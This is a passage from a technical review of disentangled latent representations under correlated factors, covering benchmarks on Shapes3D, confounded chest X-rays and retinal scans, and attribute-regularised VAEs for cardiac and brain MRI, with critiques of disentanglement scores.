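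The effect is large on Shapes3D. Under the strongest correlation, size and viewing angle score 0.38, compared with 0.09 for other pairs in the same models and 0.08 for the same pair without correlation. Most of the effect is gone at the weaker correlation of σ = 0.7. On the photographs of the robot arm, which are the most realistic images of the three datasets, correlation adds only 0.04. Correlation is only one of several causes of entanglement, since the arm's two joints scored 0.49 without any correlation on a version of the score based on mutual information, about twice the figure for other pairs.

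The usual disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem and showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. Träuble and colleagues partly attribute this to averaging, since one badly mixed pair has little effect on a score that covers many well-separated factors. Even when they restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, only DCI, which measures how far each latent number represents a single factor, tracked the mixing. A good overall score for a model of heart scans can therefore hide mixing in the pair that matters, such as age and ventricle volume, so it helps to check that pair's score separately.

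The averages do fall when more factors are involved. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, trained β-VAEs on Shapes3D with up to three correlated pairs, at a strength equivalent to a correlation of about 0.94. The DCI score, out of 100, was 70.7 without correlation, 71.6 with one pair, 55.6 with two and 37.1 with three. When a single factor was correlated with all the others, the score was 38.0. This case is probably the closest to a hospital's archive, where disease severity is correlated with age, ward and often the machine.

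Roth and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement than independence, in which latent numbers may be correlated as long as every pair of values can occur together. In each batch of images, their penalty combines one latent number from one image with a second latent number from another, finds the combination farthest from any real image's code, and shrinks that distance. Adding it to a β-VAE raised the score to 80.9 with one correlated pair, 67.6 with two and 47.9 with three. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a smaller drop on the same kind of test. Its method looks for latent parts that still give valid images when swapped between images, and its DCI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, with three training runs per setting. Both approaches suit coloured objects, which can come in any size, better than heart volumes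 and ejection fraction.

Entangled models also did better than expected on combinations they had never seen. Träuble and colleagues tested the best-scoring model trained on the most strongly correlated Shapes3D set with objects whose combination of size and angle had practically zero probability in training. The model reconstructed them correctly, and their latent codes extended the pattern formed by the codes of familiar objects. This is mildly encouraging for edited images of rare patients. But the size of a rendered block and the angle of the camera combine by simple geometry, and nobody has shown that models can extrapolate as easily to a very old brain with very small ventricles.

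### Repair with labels or pairs

Träuble and colleagues tried two ways of separating the factors again, one of which is applied after training. They used a few labelled images to find the two latent numbers that encode the correlated pair, fitted a linear regression to predict both true factors from them, and replaced the two numbers with the predictions. With 100 labels, the score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels it was still 0.15, so more labels would not have removed the rest. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the other pairs.

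The regression fails if the mixing spreads over more than two latent numbers, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. For such cases the researchers used a small neural network with 1,000 labels. The score fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. They drew the labelled images with all factors independent, so the labels covered combinations that the training set lacked and that a hospital would rarely see. The correction doesn't change the decoder, so anyone who wants to edit an image must first convert the corrected numbers back into the original ones.

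Training on paired images worked better. Each pair differed in one randomly chosen factor, with no label to show which one. The pairs followed the same correlation, so when one of the correlated factors changed, it usually changed very little. The models still often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength, which the theorem behind the method does not guarantee. Unlike follow-up scans of a patient, the images in each pair were otherwise identical.

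### Why independence is the wrong target

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) showed in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that even labels for every image do not ensure that a model will separate the factors if training also forces the parts of the code to be independent. Their models divide the code into blocks, one for each factor, and predict each factor from its own block. Many methods add a penalty on the mutual information between blocks, $I(z_1; z_2)$, which measures how much one block reveals about the other and is zero only if they are independent.

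Funke and colleagues work through an example with two factors. The earlier case of disease severity and image sharpness fits it: let $s_1$ be severity and $s_2$ sharpness, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. The model sees a noisy measurement of each, $x_1 = s_1 + n_1$ and $x_2 = s_2 + n_2$, where the noise has a variance of 0.1. (The paper states 0.01, but its results correspond to 0.1.) They then compare the best linear solutions under three training goals:

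| Training goal | Estimate of severity | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | Variance explained at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | $0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2$ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy with independent blocks | $1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy with conditionally independent blocks | proportional to $x_1$ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

A model trained only for accuracy predicts more severe disease when a scan is sharper. This helps while sharpness and severity are correlated, because it compensates for the noise in $x_1$, but it lowers accuracy in a hospital where they are unrelated.

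Forcing the blocks to be independent makes the estimates less accurate, because severity and sharpness are correlated and accurate estimates of them would be too. The resulting solution subtracts sharpness from severity, so a patient whose sharpness reading is two standard deviations above average gets a severity estimate 0.92 lower than a patient with equally severe disease and an average reading. Funke and colleagues prove more generally that if two factors share information, independent blocks cannot both hold complete information about their factors.

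The remedy is to penalise two conditional mutual information terms, $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1)$ and $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2)$. The first measures how much information the two blocks share among patients with the same true severity. If $z_1$ is simply $x_1$, it varies among equally ill patients only through noise unrelated to sharpness, so the penalty is zero. Under the first training goal, the severity estimate still rises with sharpness among these patients, so the penalty is positive. The penalty therefore removes the severity block's direct use of sharpness while allowing the correlation that comes from the patients themselves.

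For images, no formula gives the answer, so Funke and colleagues trained an encoder against a discriminator. They grouped images that shared a value of one factor and, within each group, combined one image's block for that factor with another image's remaining blocks. They trained the discriminator to distinguish these shuffled codes from the real ones, and the encoder to make the two indistinguishable.

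They tested this on photographs of faces in which being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. On test faces with the same correlation, the model trained for accuracy alone made mistakes on 4% to 5% of the common combinations (smiling men and unsmiling women), but on 33% of smiling women and 49% of unsmiling men. With the conditional penalty, errors on the rare combinations fell to 19% and 25%, while those on the common ones rose to 9%. The unconditional penalty raised errors on the common combinations to between 24% and 28%. If nine faces in ten are of a common kind, the conditional penalty raises the overall error from about 8% to about 10%, which a hospital that tests only on its own patients would see as a loss.

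The method needs labels that take a limited number of values, and someone has to decide beforehand which correlations the model should ignore. Funke and colleagues avoided VAEs because the standard VAE loss encourages all latent variables to be independent, which works against the conditional penalty.

A coarse label can also make the method fail. In *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, Hu and Chen (2026) studied labels that cover several subtypes. In one experiment, the label was whether a digit was even or odd, the other factor was its colour, and particular digits tended to have particular colours. They then reversed these correlations in the test images. Plain training got 79.2% right, compared with 56.9% for the unconditional penalty and 58.5% for the conditional penalty. Guessing would get about half right.

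The same could happen with a label such as "fracture", which covers both hairline cracks and shattered bones. If patients with shattered bones mostly go to one hospital, then severity predicts the hospital among patients labelled "fracture", and the conditional penalty will remove some of the information about severity. Hu and Chen's own method, which repeatedly sorts the codes within each label into clusters and applies the penalty within clusters, reached 85.2%. None of their seven data sets is medical.

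### A benchmark on X-rays and retinal scans

Müller and Berens (2026) brought these methods to medical images in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. Every image in their benchmark has two yes-or-no labels, one for the main task and one for a confounder:

- Morpho-MNIST contains handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder is whether the strokes are thin or thick.
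- CheXpert contains chest X-rays. The task is to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and the confounder is the patient's sex.
- The third set contains optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are cross-sections of the retina. The task is to detect drusen, small deposits beneath the retina. The confounder is an artificial filter that imitates a fault in image acquisition.

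The training images were chosen so that the two labels matched in 95% of cases. In the X-ray set, nearly all patients with an effusion were men and nearly all patients without one were women. A balanced test set had no such correlation, and an inverted test set reversed it. A classifier that has learned to recognise sex instead of fluid fails on the inverted set.

The encoder reduces each image to four numbers, two in a block $z_1$ for the diagnosis and two in a block $z_2$ for the confounder. A linear classifier reads each label from its own block. Training minimises

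$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $D$ penalises dependence between the blocks and λ sets its weight. Müller and Berens tried three versions of $D$.

Distance correlation compares the distances between patients in $z_1$ with those in $z_2$. The penalty is high if patients who are close together in one block also tend to be close together in the other, and it is zero only if the blocks are independent. The mutual information penalty uses an auxiliary network called MINE, which learns to estimate how much information the blocks share. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distribution of $z_1$ values with that of $z_2$ values and is zero when the two are the same, even if the blocks are dependent. For example, if $z_2$ were an exact copy of $z_1$, the penalty would be about zero.

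Two other methods don't use such a penalty. Adversarial training uses a single block and a second classifier that is trained to predict the confounder from it, while the encoder is trained to make that classifier fail. Rebalancing changes the data instead of the model, showing the rare combinations more often until all four are equally common. With a 95% match, each rare image must appear about 19 times as often as a common one. Müller and Berens also combined rebalancing with each of the other methods.

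The first table gives the AUC for the main task, on the balanced test set and then on the inverted one.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
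| Distance correlation | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.94 / 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.93 |

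Without mitigation, the X-ray classifier did slightly worse than guessing once the correlation reversed. On these figures, rebalancing seems to fix the problem almost completely for the X-rays. The rebalanced classifier scored 0.84, which is indistinguishable from the best result of 0.85 because scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between training runs.

For each image in the balanced test set, Müller and Berens then found the 30 nearest neighbours in the diagnosis block $z_1$ and used them to guess the confounder. If $z_1$ held no information about the confounder, only 50% of the guesses would be correct.

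| Method | Stroke thickness from $z_1$ | Sex from $z_1$ | Filter from $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 48% | 52% | 53% |
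| Mutual information + rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Without mitigation, the patient's sex could be predicted from the block reserved for effusion in 85% of cases, and effusion in only 68%. With rebalancing alone, sex could still be predicted in 67% of cases, compared with 54% when distance correlation was added, although the two classifiers scored almost the same. In a starker example from the digits, MMD with rebalancing had an AUC of 0.97 on the inverted set, yet stroke thickness could be predicted from its digit block 98% of the time.

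Both can be true because a linear classifier uses only one direction in $z_1$ and can ignore variation in the others. The other information may do no harm if a user wants only the diagnosis. It matters to anyone who labels the block "effusion" and assumes that two patients with similar codes have similar lungs, since the codes may be similar only because the patients are the same sex.

The work of Funke and colleagues helps to explain why distance correlation needed rebalancing. Two evenly split yes-or-no labels that match in 95% of cases share 0.71 of a possible 1 bit of information. Blocks that each fully encode one of these labels must share at least that much, so a penalty that pushes the blocks towards independence conflicts with accuracy. Rebalancing removes the correlation from the training data, which makes independence the right target. The good results for mutual information without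 rebalancing are harder to explain this way. That penalty is weighted rather than strictly enforced, and the auxiliary network only estimates a lower bound, so training may have reached a useful compromise. The mutual information method was also slow, taking 52 minutes on the X-rays compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the two sets of points and does not measure dependence between them.

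They also varied the strength of the correlation. On the digits, mitigation helped substantially only when the labels matched in more than 85% of cases, but on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A correlation that is harmless in one kind of image can evidently be harmful in another, so there is no general threshold below which a data set is safe.

All these models are classifiers with no decoder to generate images, so nobody can change $z_1$ and see whether fluid appears in the chest while the rest of the image stays the same. The benchmark shows that a block can predict a diagnosis without revealing one known confounder, which is a weaker result than latent control.

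### Factors that nobody recorded

A method's success on artificial images predicts little about how it will perform on images of patients. Simon and colleagues observe that VAEs tend to succeed on data whose factors are well separated, typically synthetic data, and to fail when the factors depend on each other. Failure on artificial images is more informative, because there is no obvious reason to expect a method that confuses the size of a block with the angle of the camera to do better on images of hearts.

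The researchers also created the correlations, mostly by choosing which images to include, so fully separating the factors was always correct. The same is true for severity and sharpness, but not for ageing and ventricle volume. In one of their additional experiments, Träuble and colleagues chose image pairs as if one factor caused the other, but still counted full separation as success.

A more serious difficulty is that each of these tests needs the true value of every factor it examines. Without a record of sex, Müller and Berens could not have rebalanced their X-rays, built the inverted test set or discovered what the diagnosis block still revealed about sex. X-rays also vary with the patient's build, how ill the patient was and which machine was used, and archives record these factors unevenly. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another cue once training has removed the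 first. They cite a widely used collection of Covid-19 X-rays in which almost all positive cases came from a single source, so models could recognise the source by its markers, annotations and image borders. A block may still reveal the hospital after it stops revealing the patient's sex, and none of these scores can detect this if nobody recorded the hospital.

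## Latent dimensions trained to follow clinical measurements

Attri-VAE, the heart model with 64 latent numbers, has a decoder as well as labels, unlike the classifiers that Müller and Berens tested. Its training ties chosen latent numbers to measurements from the patients' records, so researchers decide in advance which number should follow ventricle volume instead of searching for it afterwards. Pati and Lerch (2020) developed this technique, attribute regularisation, in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders* and applied it to simple shapes, handwritten digits and short melodies.

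### Putting hearts in order

Cetin and colleagues trained Attri-VAE to minimise a sum of four terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \times \text{KL} + \text{diagnosis error} + \gamma \times \text{order penalty}$$

The first two terms make up the usual VAE loss, here with β = 2. The third is the error of a small classifier that predicts from the latent code whether the patient has had a heart attack. The fourth is the attribute regularisation, with a weight γ of 200.

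The fourth term compares every pair of patients in a training batch. For a clinical factor $a$ and the latent number $z$ assigned to it, it is

$$\text{order penalty} = \text{average over all } i, j \text{ of } \big|\tanh(\delta(z_i - z_j)) - \text{sgn}(a_i - a_j)\big|$$

The sign function sgn is 1 if patient $i$ has the larger measurement, −1 if patient $j$ does, and 0 if the measurements are equal. The function tanh maps the difference between the two codes to the range from −1 to 1, and δ, which is 10 in Attri-VAE, sets how quickly the output approaches those limits.

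If three hearts have volumes of 100, 140 and 180 ml and current codes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the first two codes are in the wrong order.

| Pair | Sign of volume difference | 10 × code difference | tanh | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 140 ml | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 100 and 180 ml | −1 | −3 | −0.995 | 0.005 |
| 140 and 180 ml | −1 | −4 | −0.999 | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the mis-ordered pair, so training pushes those two codes past each other. If they swapped places, the pair would still contribute 0.24, because a gap of 0.1 is small when δ is 10. A gap of 0.3 in the right direction would bring the contribution below 0.01.

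The calculation uses only the order of the volumes. If the middle heart held 101 ml instead of 140, every figure in the last column would be the same. The trained number therefore has no units. A researcher who wants millilitres has to fit a conversion curve afterwards, and the same increase in the number may add 10 ml to a small heart and 30 ml to a large one.

Pati and Lerch say that their loss is unsuitable for binary attributes, probably because it conflicts with the KL penalty. If the attribute is sex, two women have the same value, so the sign of the difference between them is 0 and the loss is lowest when their codes are identical. The loss therefore pulls all women towards one code and all men towards another, while the KL penalty pulls everyone towards the same bell curve.

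The term does not stop the other 63 latent numbers from storing volume as well. It also does not train the decoder, because it contains codes and measurements but no images. The decoder learns only from the reconstruction error, and if the other numbers hold enough information to rebuild the heart, the decoder can ignore the labelled number without increasing that error.

### Results on 100 hearts

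Cetin and colleagues used 100 labelled heart MRI scans from the public EMIDEC collection, 67 showing an infarct and 33 showing a healthy heart. They trained on 70 scans and tested on 30. They compared Attri-VAE with AR-VAE, which lacks the diagnostic classifier, and with a β-VAE, which has no labelled numbers. The five scores below have a maximum of 1, and the last is an average over seven factors.

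| Score | What it measures | β-VAE | AR-VAE | Attri-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Whether each latent number holds information about only one factor | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | How much more the most informative latent number reveals about a factor than the runner-up | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Separated attribute predictability (SAP) | How much better the best latent number predicts a factor than the runner-up | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
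| Spearman correlation | How closely the best latent number ranks patients in the order of the factor | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Interpretability | How well a single latent number predicts a factor, using a straight-line fit | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The β-VAE has a very high modularity of 0.97 even though, judging by its other scores, hardly any of its latent dimensions track a clinical factor. Pati and Lerch found the same pattern and traced it to the modularity formula, which divides by the largest amount of information that a dimension holds about any factor, so only the proportions affect the score. A dimension that holds 0.01 bits about volume and 0.001 bits about age scores the same as one that holds 1 bit about volume and 0.1 bits about age.

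Attri-VAE's mutual information gap of 0.60 is harder to interpret. Cetin and colleagues take it as a sign that latent dimensions other than the labelled ones also share a lot of information with the factors, since the loss allows this. However, correlated factors would lower the gap even in a perfect model. Suppose two latent dimensions follow two factors exactly, and the factors have a correlation of 0.9. Each dimension then explains 81% of the variance in the other's factor, so a separation score based on explained variance could not exceed 0.19. A low score can therefore result from a badly organised latent space or from factors that are correlated in the patients themselves.

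A more serious problem is that a dimension could score high on interpretability without visibly affecting the images. Changing the dimensions for gender and age had no visible effect, yet they scored 0.98 and 0.93, about as high as wall thickness (0.95) and higher than left ventricular volume (0.89), whose dimension visibly enlarged the chamber. The dimension for tobacco use also had no visible effect, and the researchers left all three traversals out of their figures.

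They offer two explanations. One is the difficulty with binary attributes, which may apply to gender but can't apply to age. The other is that age affects a heart through its shape and brightness, so changing age alone while holding every other attribute fixed is too restrictive. The structure of the loss makes this worse, because an encoder can infer age from wall thickness and volume and write it into the labelled number, while the decoder rebuilds the heart from the numbers for thickness and volume without using the one for age.

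The choice of factors may also have helped. The team selected gender, age and tobacco use because, among the clinical records, these best separated healthy people from patients with infarcts. Adding the diagnostic classifier raised the interpretability score for age from 0.84 to 0.93. The "age" dimension may therefore partly encode the diagnosis, which would be difficult to detect with only 30 test patients.

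The researchers tested only diagnosis on outside data. A version of Attri-VAE trained on radiomics features (computed descriptions of shape and texture) correctly classified 29 of the 30 EMIDEC test patients (97%). On 40 people from another collection, ACDC, half of them healthy, its accuracy fell to 58%, and its AUC of 0.52 was close to guessing. The accuracy of the version with age and gender fell from 93% to 55%. A conventional classifier that used radiomics features directly was less accurate on EMIDEC (77%) but slightly more accurate on ACDC (60%).

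Cetin and colleagues point out that the two collections use different MRI techniques. EMIDEC has delayed-enhancement scans, for which patients receive a contrast agent that makes scar tissue bright, while ACDC has cine scans, which film the beating heart. A classifier that had learned to rely on bright scars would fail on cine scans, though the team says more work is needed to find the main cause. The test provides little evidence of how well Attri-VAE would do on delayed-enhancement scans from another hospital.

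### Sharper images and correlated volumes

Attri-VAE's reconstructions are blurry, as VAE images tend to be. *Attribute Regularized Soft Introspective Variational Autoencoder for Interpretable Cardiac Disease Classification* (2023) describes AR-SIVAE, which is trained adversarially, like a GAN, but uses its encoder as the discriminator. The encoder learns to map real scans to codes close to the bell curve and generated scans to codes far from it, while the decoder learns to produce images that the encoder maps close to the curve.

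The experiments used single slices from 150 ACDC scans, with three labelled factors: the volumes of the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle. Perceptual error (LPIPS) fell from 0.25 with Attri-VAE to 0.09. Interpretability rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and SAP from 0.51 to 0.59. But the sharper images were no more accurate in shape. Reconstructions sometimes differed from the original in the outline of the right ventricle, and every model in the comparison failed to reproduce the thickness of the heart muscle, which is worrying in a model with a latent dimension meant to represent muscle volume.

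The researchers then trained a classifier on the codes to sort people into five groups, one healthy and four with different heart conditions. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, and found that the classifier relied almost entirely on the three labelled numbers. It recognised a thickened heart muscle mainly from the muscle number and an enlarged left ventricle mainly from the left-ventricle number, as a cardiologist would expect. But with Attri-VAE codes, it recognised abnormal right ventricles mostly from the numbers for the left ventricle and the muscle.

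This transparency greatly reduced accuracy. AR-SIVAE reached 58% and Attri-VAE 54%, compared with up to 91% for methods that aren't limited to interpretable codes. Most of the loss comes from the choice of factors, because the three volumes don't describe a heart well enough to diagnose it. Even a standard classifier given their true values reached only 60%.

Di Folco, Bercea and colleagues (2024) tested the same design on a larger scale in *Interpretable Representation Learning of Cardiac MRI via Attribute Regularization*. They used data from 5,360 UK Biobank participants who reported no cardiovascular disease, and trained six of the 128 latent dimensions to follow the volumes of both ventricles and the heart muscle, each measured when the heart was full and again after it contracted. These volumes are strongly correlated because they all tend to be larger in a larger heart.

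| Model | Labelled numbers | Interpretability | SAP | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | No | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Attri-VAE | Yes | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| SIVAE | No | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| AR-SIVAE | Yes | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Labelling made each volume much easier to predict from its best latent number, but much harder to attribute to that number alone. Di Folco and colleagues define SAP as the difference in interpretability between the two best latent numbers, so the second-best number in Attri-VAE must score about 0.79 on average, up from 0.18 in the β-VAE. They explain that when the factors are correlated, several labelled numbers can predict the same factor. This is expected, because numbers trained to follow correlated volumes have to be correlated themselves. But a user who changes the "right ventricle" number while holding the "left ventricle" number fixed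 is asking for a heart that the training data rarely contains.

In the paper's public peer reviews, two of the three reviewers wanted stronger experiments before recommending acceptance, and one of them objected that the paper doesn't test interpretability on any later task. Di Folco and colleagues replied that a rigorous test would not fit in the available space, and conceded that the method has trouble with highly correlated attributes.

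### ICAM-reg and the ageing brain

*ICAM-Reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2023) combines a VAE with a GAN to analyse brain scans. It divides the latent code into two parts rather than labelling single latent numbers. The attribute part is for everything that distinguishes two classes, such as old and young brains, and the content part is for everything else, such as the brain's individual shape.

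Adversarial training drives class information out of the content code. The attribute code feeds a classifier and a regression layer, which predicts a continuous value such as age. To make an old brain look young, the program keeps the scan's content code and draws random attribute codes until the classifier labels one as young. It then decodes the two codes together and subtracts the original scan from the result to map the changes.

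| Task | Scans | ICAM-reg | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of adults in UK Biobank | 21,388 | average error 2.20 years | 2.14 to 4.01 years for other deep-learning methods |
| Age at birth, from scans of newborns | 699 | average error 0.81 weeks | 1.53 weeks for a plain network |
| Score on a 30-point cognitive test, the MMSE | 1,053 | average error 2.82 points | none |
| Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment | 1,053 | 60.7% correct | 61.7% for a plain network |

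The result for adult age is good. The comparison for newborns may make ICAM-reg look better than it is, because Bass and colleagues first trained it on the adult brains and describe no such training for the plain network. The results for cognitive scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that gave everyone the average score would be wrong by roughly 3 points, judging by the spread of scores among the test patients. The researchers suggest that removing the confounding effects of age, sex and scanner site might improve the results on these patients.

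They tested the edited images more thoroughly than the heart studies did. They trained a separate classifier, a pseudo-oracle, on real scans and used it to classify brain scans that ICAM, the version without regression, had changed from one age group to the other. It classified 82% of the rejuvenated brains as young and 87% of the aged ones as old. For brains rejuvenated by VA-GAN, an earlier method, it classified 12% as young.

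Bass and colleagues also had scans taken about two years apart, before and after patients progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. The difference between a patient's two scans shows how that brain changed. Ordinary ageing also contributes to this difference, as they acknowledge, but it is about as close as anyone can come to a true counterfactual for a patient. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real difference, ICAM-reg's maps scored 0.66 for one direction of change and 0.61 for the other. ICAM scored slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.65, while the best heat-map method scored 0.54 and 0.53.

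A test on newborns was less successful. Some preterm babies have small lesions in the white matter, and the researchers checked whether the maps for birth age marked them. In babies born at term, the maps covered 80% of the lesions, but only 0.4% of what they marked was lesion. Bass and colleagues attribute the low second figure to widespread differences in brain maturity, which the maps are supposed to show. But the 80% alone is not evidence of detection, since a map that marked the whole brain would cover every lesion.

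The design also inherently handles correlated factors poorly. Because the content code must not contain information about the class, anything that differs between the classes ends up in the attribute code. This is right for large ventricles, which are part of ageing, but if the older patients had mostly gone to one hospital, the look of that hospital's scans would end up in the attribute code too.

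### Successors from 2025 and 2026

More recent models try to fix some of these gaps in the loss. *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) uses separate parts of the code for disease, recorded characteristics such as age or site, and individual variation. For age, it compares pairs of patients as Attri-VAE does, but the target similarity is 1 minus the absolute difference between their rescaled ages, so it depends on the size of the age gap and not on which patient is older. To reduce leakage into the rest of the code, *Disentangling Representation using Attributes-based Gaussian Estimation for Medical Sound Diagnosis* (Zhao, 2026) trains a VAE for sound recordings to minimise the mutual information between the labelled part of the code and the remainder. This penalises the leakage that Pati and Lerch's loss allows, but Funke and colleagues showed that forcing independence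 also removes useful information when the factors are actually correlated.

In *An Explainable Framework for the Relationship between Dementia and Metabolism Patterns*, Vázquez-García, Martínez-Murcia and colleagues (2026) replace the pairwise comparison with an ordinary correlation. Their VAE reduces a PET scan of the brain's glucose use to eight numbers. Training raises the correlation between the first number, $z_0$, and the score on the ADAS13 cognitive test, and between the second, $z_1$, and age. They split their 3,466 scans by patient, so no test patient appeared in training.

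In the test set, $z_0$ had a correlation of 0.79 with the cognitive score and 0.48 with the volume of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Training did not use hippocampal volume. The accuracy of $z_0$ in distinguishing patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people was 80%, compared with 96% for the cognitive test itself. When the team weighted the correlation term too heavily, the correlation approached 1 but the code became uninformative.

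Their claim that $z_0$ is disentangled from age rests on weaker evidence. They decoded images for many combinations of $z_0$ and $z_1$ and fitted an equation to the brightness of each point:

$$\text{brightness} = \alpha + \beta_0 z_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \gamma z_0 z_1$$

The paper presents an interaction coefficient γ close to zero as proof of separation, but γ measures only whether the effect of $z_0$ depends on the value of $z_1$. If moving $z_0$ produced a mixture of dementia and normal ageing, and moving $z_1$ added more ageing, γ would also be zero. The correlation between $z_0$ and age would be a more direct check, but the paper does not report it.

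Other researchers keep clinical measurements out of training. *Latent Representation Learning from 3D Brain MRI for Latent Analysis and Prediction* (2025) does this for multiple sclerosis, using the measurements only afterwards to analyse the code and predict cognitive biomarkers. An association found this way is more informative than one imposed by the loss. *Low-Rank-Modulated Functa* (2026) compresses each frame of a heart ultrasound video to as few as two numbers, without attribute labels. The codes of successive frames trace a continuous path as the heart beats. They also retain enough information to estimate ejection fraction, so a code can evidently hold a clinical measurement without having a separate number for it.

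Some authors have also become more careful about what they claim. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025), which calls itself a cautionary tale, statistically compares the brain regions behind each latent dimension with a standard anatomical atlas rather than relying on a convincing picture. *A latent ODE approach to full-cycle biventricular cardiac motion modeling* (2026) models the beating heart with a prior that depends on the patient's characteristics, much as in the iVAE. The paper reports that this makes the similarities between patients more reproducible, but it does not claim that the code is unique or that any single coordinate has a physiological meaning.

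### Measuring the decoded image

All five scores compare codes with real patients' records, without using decoded images. They test the first of the five claims behind a label such as "ventricle volume", that the code predicts the measurement. MIG and SAP also show whether other latent numbers predict the measurement. This is relevant to the claim that nothing else changes, but cannot establish that claim.

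The decoder determines whether changing a latent number changes the attribute it was trained to follow. Pati and Lerch tested this directly, since a program can measure the thickness of a digit or count the notes in a melody. They decoded a grid of latent codes, measured the results and found that most attributes rose steadily as their own latent number increased. Rhythmic complexity in folk tunes, which has a correlation of about 0.89 with note density, did not rise steadily, and the model gave poor control over it despite its interpretability score of 0.83.

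The same test could be done for hearts, with a segmentation program outlining the chamber in each decoded image and calculating its volume. Cetin et al. and Di Folco et al. instead print the traversals and let readers judge by eye. Readers can see a ventricle grow this way, but they cannot tell whether it grew by 10 ml or 40 ml, or whether the muscle around it grew too.

Pati and Lerch also tested whether the rest of the image stayed the same. They altered each of 10,000 handwritten digits in 60 ways and used a classifier to check whether each result was still the same digit. AR-VAE preserved the digit much more often than the β-VAE did. The Attri-VAE study did not run an equivalent test, such as enlarging the ventricle in the image of a patient with an infarct and measuring the scar before and after. Pati and Lerch doubt that users need independent control of strongly correlated attributes,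 and suggest training a separate model for each attribute if they do. Training separate models made their melodies more coherent, but it would not isolate a clinical factor, because a model trained with labels only for ventricle volume would be even less likely to keep ejection fraction fixed.

The fourth claim, anatomical plausibility, gets the least attention. The LPIPS figures for both heart models compare real scans with their reconstructions, so they don't cover edited hearts. A reconstruction can also score well even if its muscle thickness is wrong.

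The Shapley analysis of AR-SIVAE addresses the fifth claim, that the diagnostic model uses the factor, but only for a classifier trained on the codes. Such a classifier can use only the information that the encoder kept. A classifier that works on the scan itself, like those that reached 91%, can use anything in the image, and a label on a latent dimension in a different model is no evidence of what that classifier uses.

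## Directions in trained models and grading disease along them

Attribute regularisation needs clinical measurements before training starts. Researchers can instead train a model on unlabelled scans and look for a clinical direction in its latent space afterwards. This suits hospitals, which have many scans and few expert grades, and one trained model can then serve several diseases. The direction can combine all the latent numbers rather than follow a single one.

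*Semantic Latent Space Regression of Diffusion Autoencoders for Vertebral Fracture Grading* (Keicher, Atad and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to compression fractures of the spine, in which a weakened vertebra collapses. Radiologists grade these fractures on the Genant scale by how much height the vertebra has lost. Grade 0 is no fracture, grade 1 is a loss of up to 25%, grade 2 is a loss of 25% to 40%, and grade 3 is a loss of more than 40%. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other diseases.

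### From a latent code to a fracture grade

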